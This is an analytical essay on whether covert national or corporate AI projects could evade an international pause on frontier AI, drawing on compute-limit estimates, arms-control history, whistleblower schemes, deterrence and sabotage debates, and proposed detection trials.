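In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimated progress at small scale by training models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year.

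This is much slower than the sixfold estimate. Part of the gap may come from scale, because Ho and colleagues assumed that gains are the same at every scale and did not have enough data to test this. Other possible reasons are that Patel and Han used only public methods, easy benchmarks and the first stage of training, called pretraining. The importance of data both helps and hinders a covert project, because public data is as easy to copy as a public algorithm, but companies can keep their best data to themselves.

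Rules that stop the growth of compute might also slow algorithmic progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) start from METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, which grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, as did compute. They model investment in compute as a source of better algorithms and conclude that capability should grow in proportion to compute. If so, a covert project could not expect the usual threefold or sixfold gains once the large companies had stopped expanding. Whitfill and colleagues assume that software alone cannot drive an intelligence explosion, and they describe their experimental support as limited.

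Restricting research directly would slow it further. Scher guesses that a ban with credible penalties would cut the world's total effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level. Suppose efficiency had been improving sixfold a year and effort fell to 10%. If progress slowed in proportion, a 30-fold improvement in efficiency would take 19 years instead of two. If progress were proportional to the square root of effort, it would take six. The 1–10% figure is speculative, and Scher adds that nobody has publicly established how far a lack of compute holds frontier research back.

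### Training spread across many sites

Algorithmic progress can also make a group of chips harder to define in law. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Jack Clark, reported in February that Google DeepMind had found a way to train models across separate data centres that used network capacity 100 times more efficiently. Clark pointed out that much AI policy assumes governments can control development by watching large data centres. If developers no longer need one large site, a rule that covers only large sites will miss some of the training it is meant to catch.

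MIRI's draft treaty originally defined a covered cluster to include chips in different places if they worked together, so distributed training was illegal. But MIRI found that inspectors who came across a small group of chips might be unable to tell that it was part of a larger cluster. In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a researcher reviewed the published experiments and built a simulator to extrapolate from them to larger training runs than anyone had attempted.

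MIRI therefore changed the definition. A cluster is now covered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s, even if their computing power is below the limit. MIRI claims this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered chips and forces the evader to use five times as many separate groups of chips.

The claim comes from a summary that MIRI published in April 2026, ahead of the full report, and it depends on how well the simulator predicts runs that nobody has tried. Algorithmic progress would also soon offset the higher cost. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, a doubling of cost disappears in under eight months. If it becomes six times more efficient, the doubling disappears in under five. The increase in the number of groups may be more useful, because each one needs people to install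 and maintain it. MIRI puts the total in the tens of thousands.

Each reduction in the limits also brings more universities and small businesses under the rules, whereas MIRI wanted limits lenient enough that ordinary people would never break them by accident. Lowering the limits would keep up with better methods for a time, but eventually inspectors would have to monitor a great many owners who pose no danger.

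### Starting from an open model

A covert project may not have to train its first model, because some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. According to *Red Lines* (2026), an assessment of Chinese AI, at least seven Chinese developers now produce open-weight models that are very good at programming and reasoning. A project that downloads one gets the result of the original training run while using almost no computing power itself.

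The project would then need computing power only for further training and research. With 1,000 H100e, it would reach MIRI's limit on further training, 10²³ FLOP, in under three days. A breach would therefore need far fewer chips than training an equally capable model from scratch.

Open models could also do some of the research. Scher notes that AI systems are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. In the formula Tadepalli uses, ten times as much research labour would make progress about 3.5 times faster. But a project with few chips would have to divide them between running these systems and testing the ideas they produce.

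A downloaded model would bring the project only to the level of public models. To go further, the project would have to make or copy new discoveries. How much an open model shortens a covert project therefore depends on how far public models are from the danger level when the restrictions begin, and on whether companies may keep releasing better ones. Plan A would make the research public but keep the finished models secure.

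### Measurements that would narrow the estimates

AI companies already have much of the missing data. Davidson thinks they probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and he asks them to publish results that would show how much that progress depends on scale. A useful test of what covert projects could achieve would be to measure the gain from each of the main innovations of recent years at 10²⁰, 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. If most of the gain appeared in the smallest runs, a few hidden servers could make real progress, and compute limits would need to fall quickly. Small projects would depend much more on copying if the gain appeared only in the largest runs.

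Companies have begun to publish their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. A lower loss is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record in November 2026, and Anthropic responded with its own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). If outsiders also knew the compute used for each model, they could calculate how quickly training is becoming more efficient. Kaplan warns that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Companies would have to publish separate figures for that stage.

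Better evidence about efficiency would not show how much compute is needed for research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute and how much of their research is done by AI. The compute figures would show how much companies use for research now, but not how much they need. To measure that, a company could give several research teams a hundredth of their usual compute for a few months and compare their progress with that of other teams.

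Under Gan's square-root rule, the teams in such a trial would work at a tenth of their normal speed, and under the formula that Tadepalli uses, at about an eighth. If they worked at half their normal speed, Plan A's estimate of more than a decade would be far too long. The teams would have to work without new results from the rest of the company, because otherwise the trial would measure how well they could copy those results.

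## Whether a secret project would be discovered, and whether that would stop it

A covert project with few chips would probably need years to build anything dangerous, and it would have to stay hidden the whole time. Investigators could learn of it from sources other than chip monitoring, such as an unhappy employee, an intercepted message or a payment that makes no commercial sense. Scher catalogues 28 measures for enforcing a ban on AI research. Eight of them target covert projects, twelve target organisations that have declared themselves, and five target chips that the authorities already monitor. The other three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

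Scher ranks each group by informally weighing costs and benefits. For covert projects, he puts whistleblowers first and intelligence on known suspects second, with lie detectors and sting operations at the bottom. No covert AI project is known, so this ranking can't be checked against one, and the best evidence comes from secret weapons programmes.

### People who might talk

An insider can explain what a building full of chips is for, which is rarely clear from satellite images. But insiders who talk may lose their jobs and, in some countries, be imprisoned. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

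MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would protect whistleblowers instead of paying them. Governments would offer them and their families asylum and arrange safe travel. Employers could not enforce secrecy agreements against whistleblowers, and a government that let them suffer retaliation would breach the treaty. Contractors and suppliers would have the same protection. MIRI mentions rewards as a possible addition, but warns that governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their country.

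The number of people who could talk is fairly small. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. It started from the 2,708 contributors credited on six recent models and allowed for companies that publish no such lists. David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget to develop a frontier model. Even if tens of thousands of researchers matter, as Scher estimates, intelligence agencies could follow a good share of them.

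A project with fewer staff is much more likely to stay secret. Suppose each staff member had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the project each year. With 1,000 staff, the chance that somebody reported it would be 63% in the first year and more than 99% within five years. With 50 staff, it would be only 22% within five years.

Automation could remove much of the risk of a leak. If AI systems take over the research, as Scher expects, the remaining insiders might be technicians who install chips without knowing what they are used for.

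Known companies are easier to watch. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors inside them, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Under a cheaper measure, at least five employees from different divisions would regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. Scher expects this to fail against a highly competent adversary, but it would give an honest employee a chance to refuse to sign.

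### Looking for a project nobody has declared

Intelligence agencies would start with the people and organisations they already suspected. They could intercept communications, talk to researchers' acquaintances, and search financial records for chip rentals or unusual hiring. Financial records are probably more useful against a company than a state. At 2025 prices, 5,000 H100s would cost about $155 million, which would stand out in a start-up's accounts but would be hard to notice in a large country's defence budget.

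A project is harder to find when nobody knows whom to suspect. Scher thinks AI research is more difficult to detect than past weapons programmes because it leaves so few physical traces. Treaties can at least forbid countries to obstruct the search. From SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010, arms treaties between Washington and Moscow forbade each side to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, such as satellites. MIRI's draft contains the same rule and also forbids deliberate concealment.

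AI may change intelligence work as well. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but flood the world with disinformation and noise. AI may also make electronic communications less secure. The article concludes that human sources will become more important, though they could become harder to meet because counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where foreign case officers will operate.

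Inspectors could interview researchers. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on forbidden topics, and the researcher's own government could send an observer to prevent misconduct. But a frightened scientist is unlikely to say much in front of that observer. The draft would also let officials monitor where such researchers work. The International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, is a friendlier precedent.

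Better lie detectors would make interviews much more valuable. The AI Futures Project lists them among its "silver bullet" technologies, along with methods for auditing AI work without exposing private data. Current lie detectors are poor. The CIA and the National Security Agency give all their staff polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. He would treat even a weak signal as a reason to investigate further. A government could also use lie detectors to hunt for dissidents, and Scher warns that several of his measures could serve political repression without safeguards.

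Searches of offices and computers may produce firmer evidence, because researchers tend to record their ideas and experiments. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants to prevent both lax self-policing and abuse by foreigners.

### The record in arms control

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying precedent. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then greatly expanded its work on them, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States suspected the true cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders argued about it for years. Western governments first got a detailed account of the programme in 1989, 17 years after the treaty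 was signed, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, defected to Britain.

Soviet staff kept their secret far better than the staff in the earlier illustration. If the programme had an average of 20,000 employees over 16 years, it went 320,000 person-years before its first senior defection. At that rate, a covert AI project with 1,000 people would have only about a 3% chance of a senior defection in ten years. The comparison is rough, since many Soviet employees knew little about the purpose of their work and few could travel abroad. Still, a closed state can evidently keep a very large project secret for years.

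Syria was less successful at hiding a much smaller project. It began to build a nuclear reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001, with North Korean help. Satellites could see the building, but its exterior did not reveal its purpose. Early in 2007, after about six years of secrecy, Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside. Israel bombed the site that September, before the reactor had started. The international inspectors responsible for checking Syria's nuclear declarations had not found the reactor.

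In Plan A's covert branch, a Chinese project hides from 2030 until it succeeds around 2044. If the project kept its secret as long as Syria did, other governments would find it in 2036, eight years before it was due to succeed. If it kept its secret as long as the Soviet Union did, it would succeed three years before anyone had firm evidence of it.

Governments can also make the opposite mistake and believe in a secret programme that does not exist, as happened with Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, foreign governments had underestimated Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and afterwards their analysts were inclined to assume the worst. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, saying that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. Part of their case rested on a defector's invented story about mobile laboratories. UN inspectors had searched for nearly four months before the invasion and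 found no stockpiles of such weapons. The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for more than a year after the invasion before concluding in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

Whistleblowers, Scher's first choice, can be wrong or dishonest. A reward or the promise of asylum gives people a reason to report real projects, but also to invent others. Inspectors could check such reports, but governments might ignore their findings, as some did when they went to war in Iraq even though the inspectors there were right.

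In the 1963 test-ban talks, doubts about cheating did damage without anyone having to hide anything. Daley explains that seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year was a political one about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty left out underground tests, so both sides legally continued them for decades. Daley expects similar disputes about AI, in which opponents of an agreement treat every imaginable form of evasion as proof that nobody could verify the agreement.

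The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections to settle such doubts. Since 1997, any member has been able to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse. No member has ever demanded one. A government that did would be publicly accusing another state, might have to reveal how it got its information, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing.

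MIRI modelled its challenge inspections on the convention's but made them harder to start. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, whereas MIRI's version needs a consensus to go ahead. Governments have never used the convention's challenge inspections in nearly 30 years, so they are unlikely to make much use of MIRI's weaker version. Routine visits might work better, because nobody would have to make an accusation.

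These cases are not a fair sample of secret programmes, because they exclude any that were never found. A covert AI project could be harder to find than a weapons programme, since it might need fewer people and less conspicuous buildings. But AI chips typically last only a few years, so a project that took more than a decade would have to keep obtaining new ones, and each purchase could expose it.

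### Plan A's odds

Plan A estimates that, in its scenario, there is around a 10% chance that a covert project builds AI better than top human experts before 2040 without anyone detecting it. It puts the chance that the agreement itself dissolves or seriously weakens by then at about 50%.

The 10% figure accounts for several obstacles. The project would have to stay hidden, and it would start with roughly a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the agreement. It also could not easily use the powerful AI systems that others were using legally, because monitors would check what those systems worked on. The authors combine these assumptions in a model of AI progress, but the result depends heavily on judgement. The team was divided, and one member writes in *Additional research for Plan A* that further work could significantly improve the analysis.

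The largest uncertainty may be whether a discovery will let a small project do what now takes a huge one. The paper calls such leaps rare and notes that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. This is reasonable evidence that leaps have been rare, but weaker evidence that they would stay rare once AI systems do much of the research.

On these figures, the agreement is five times as likely to fail as a covert project is to succeed. But the two risks are connected, because suspicion of cheating could break the agreement, and a false alarm might do this as easily as a real breach. The 50% figure is also a judgement about politics over more than ten years, and nobody has much of a track record of making such judgements.

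### When cheating would not pay

Detection can prevent a covert project without finding it, if a government expects to be caught and decides not to start. Let *p* be the chance that other governments catch and punish the project in time, and *L* the loss this would cause. Let *s* be the chance that the project succeeds, and *G* the gain from success. Cheating does not pay when

*p* × *L* > *s* × *G*

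The table gives four examples with hypothetical probabilities, in which the loss and the gain are both set at 100. The first two rows assume that every project succeeds unless other governments catch it.

| Situation | Chance of punishment | Chance of success | Expected loss | Expected gain | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% detection | 70% | 30% | 70 | 30 | No |
| 10% detection | 10% | 90% | 10 | 90 | Yes |
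| 10% detection, but only one undetected project in ten succeeds | 10% | 9% | 10 | 9 | No, narrowly |
| 70% detection, but governments act on only half of what they detect | 35% | 65% | 35 | 65 | Yes |

With 10% detection, the loss would have to be more than nine times the gain to deter a project that was otherwise sure to succeed. The third row shows that limits on chips and research matter even when detection is weak, because if they make success unlikely, a small risk of punishment may be enough to deter a project. In the fourth row, investigators do their job well but governments fail to respond, so cheating is again worth the risk. With 70% detection, governments would have to act on more than about 71% of their discoveries to deter cheating.

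It is difficult to make a state lose much by being caught. The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues point out that a state whose AI programme is destroyed ends up in much the same position as if it had stopped voluntarily. If destruction is the only punishment, the additional loss is mainly the money and effort already spent. A real deterrent would need a further penalty, such as sanctions or the loss of access to chips and markets.

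Company executives have more to fear, because a court could imprison them. Small groups with strong convictions may not weigh risks and benefits this way, so governments would have to rely on limiting what such groups can obtain.

The gain is just as hard to estimate. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on AI deterrence, observes that the prize may look like permanent dominance and the alternative like subjugation. A government that believed this might accept terrible odds. But leaders often avoid gambles even when the average outcome looks favourable, and the prospect of losing a huge investment could deter them. MIRI concludes that this uncertainty could encourage either caution or recklessness.

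### From sanctions to sabotage

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a government with a concern would first notify the other side, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the Executive Council then found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions".

Protective Actions are a last resort against a state or group that is trying to build superintelligence. They include cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, governments would first try economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that attacked would have to say publicly, as soon as security allowed, what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to seize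 territory or change a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate if the action met these conditions.

A state needs only "credible evidence" to attack, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards. This allows a quick response, but it also lets one government start a war over a mistake. In 2003 the United States and Britain considered their evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction credible, and it was wrong.

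*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which could begin without a treaty. The authors expect that rivals will sabotage any state that seeks sole control of superintelligence, and that this prospect can deter states from trying. The responses start with espionage and covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally threats against assets unrelated to AI. The name recalls nuclear mutual assured destruction, but MAIM depends on attacking before a rival succeeds rather than retaliating afterwards.

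Sabotage may only delay a secret project. According to MIRI, even the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy and switch off machines that are under attack. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never stopped it.

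Iran's nuclear programme also shows how long such a contest can last. The UN imposed sanctions, the Stuxnet cyberattack struck in about 2010, and Iran accepted limits in 2015, after which most of the UN sanctions ended. These measures may have delayed an Iranian bomb by years, but in June 2025 Israel and the United States still thought it necessary to bomb Iranian nuclear sites.

North Korea's nuclear program shows that discovery may not stop a secret project. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection, after intelligence and its own measurements suggested that North Korea had hidden some of its plutonium production. North Korea refused, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Other governments knew about the breach but were unwilling to accept the consequences of stopping it. They would find it even harder to punish China or the United States, because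 much of the world depends on them for trade and security.

Defection did not end the Soviet programme at once either. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, but it continued until the Soviet Union had collapsed. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and foreign inspectors never gained access to the main military laboratories.

A further problem is that the owner of a finished AI model can copy it and move it elsewhere. Daley argues that a system that finds a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Bombing a reactor before it starts can set a country back by years, but bombing a data centre after the owner has moved the model may achieve very little.

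### Whether rivals could see the danger in time

Deterrence through sabotage also requires each side to know roughly how far the other has got. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could know this, and sets out four problems in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

Spies can count chips and data centres, but Arnold thinks new algorithms may matter as much. He points to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 even though China was already under close watch. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for anyone to respond, and progress may be spread across many laboratories, at least a dozen in the United States alone. Spying on a rival's progress also looks much like stealing its secrets, so it could increase tension. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise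 questions the common assumption that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence and attack, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design until it was too late. Each side would know the other could make these mistakes, and might attack first to avoid falling victim to one.

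Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Rivals who can't see each other clearly have reason to panic whether or not anyone has written down a theory of deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that agreed warnings, gradual escalation and inspections would make mistakes less likely. They also think most forecasts give governments months or years, not days, to react once AI has fully taken over AI research.

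Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without an exact red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to bring down the US power grid. For AI, Hendrycks and Khoja would start by deterring fully automated AI research and make the line clearer through continuing talks.

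This answers Arnold's charge that MAIM creates the instability, but not his doubt about whether anyone would see the danger. MIRI finds the argument circular, because *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, yet a state that cannot see whether its rival has crossed the line has trouble making a credible threat. MIRI would move the line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Governments could see these more easily and would have longer to respond.

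Hendrycks and Khoja also rely on frontier data centres being too large and hot to hide easily. This is a good argument about an open race, but a covert project would be designed to avoid such sites, and a threat to destroy data centres would do little to deter someone who expects theirs to stay hidden. Sabotage is therefore more convincing as a way to stop a known project than to deter a hidden one, unless intelligence agencies are good at finding hidden projects.

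False alarms are likely where covert projects are rare. Suppose governments suspected 100 sites, five of which housed covert projects, and intelligence analysts flagged 80% of those five and 10% of the others. They would flag four covert projects and nine or ten innocent sites, so only about 30% of their alarms would be correct. A government that bombed every flagged site would hit more than two innocent sites for each covert project.

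Inspections could change this a great deal. If inspectors visited all the flagged sites and cleared nine-tenths of the innocent ones, about one innocent site would remain alongside the four real projects. Some innocent owners would refuse a visit to protect military or commercial secrets, and other governments would have to judge how strongly a refusal suggested a secret project. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years in the 1990s, which helped persuade foreign governments that it still had something to hide.

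### How to measure the odds

Governments could test their ability to find covert projects by staging some. One team would set up a mock project in a cooperating country, with real staff, purchases and buildings but harmless computing work. Investigators would then try to find it without knowing where it was or whether it existed. The organisers would record how long the search took, which evidence exposed the project and how many innocent organisations came under suspicion. Some trials should have no project at all, to measure how often investigators accuse someone anyway.

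Even a few trials with mock projects would help. If investigators found seven out of ten, the true detection rate could be from about 35% to 93%. But the result would practically rule out a rate as low as 10%, at which the chance of finding even five or more out of ten is less than 0.2%. The trials should compare projects with 1,000 staff and projects with 20, because automation could make small teams normal. Volunteers in an exercise would not fear prison or feel loyal to a cause, so the trials would test detection through purchases and buildings better than detection through whistleblowers.

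Daley suggests how rival governments could come to trust such results. They would agree in advance on what kind of evasion to test, disclose who paid for the work and have independent teams repeat it. A panel they all trust could keep the methods secret and publish only the conclusions and the range of uncertainty. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods for detecting nuclear tests before governments adopted them in the 1996 test-ban treaty. Daley warns that governments will not have that much time with AI, and wants short rounds of testing that could start unofficially.

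A staged project can't show whether governments would act on a real discovery. The best advance evidence that they would act would be commitments that are hard to abandon, such as laws that automatically impose specified sanctions once inspectors confirm a breach. Daley wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious violation and on graduated consequences, beginning with closer inspection or the suspension of market access. A government that refuses to accept even these consequences for itself gives others reason to doubt that it intends to comply.
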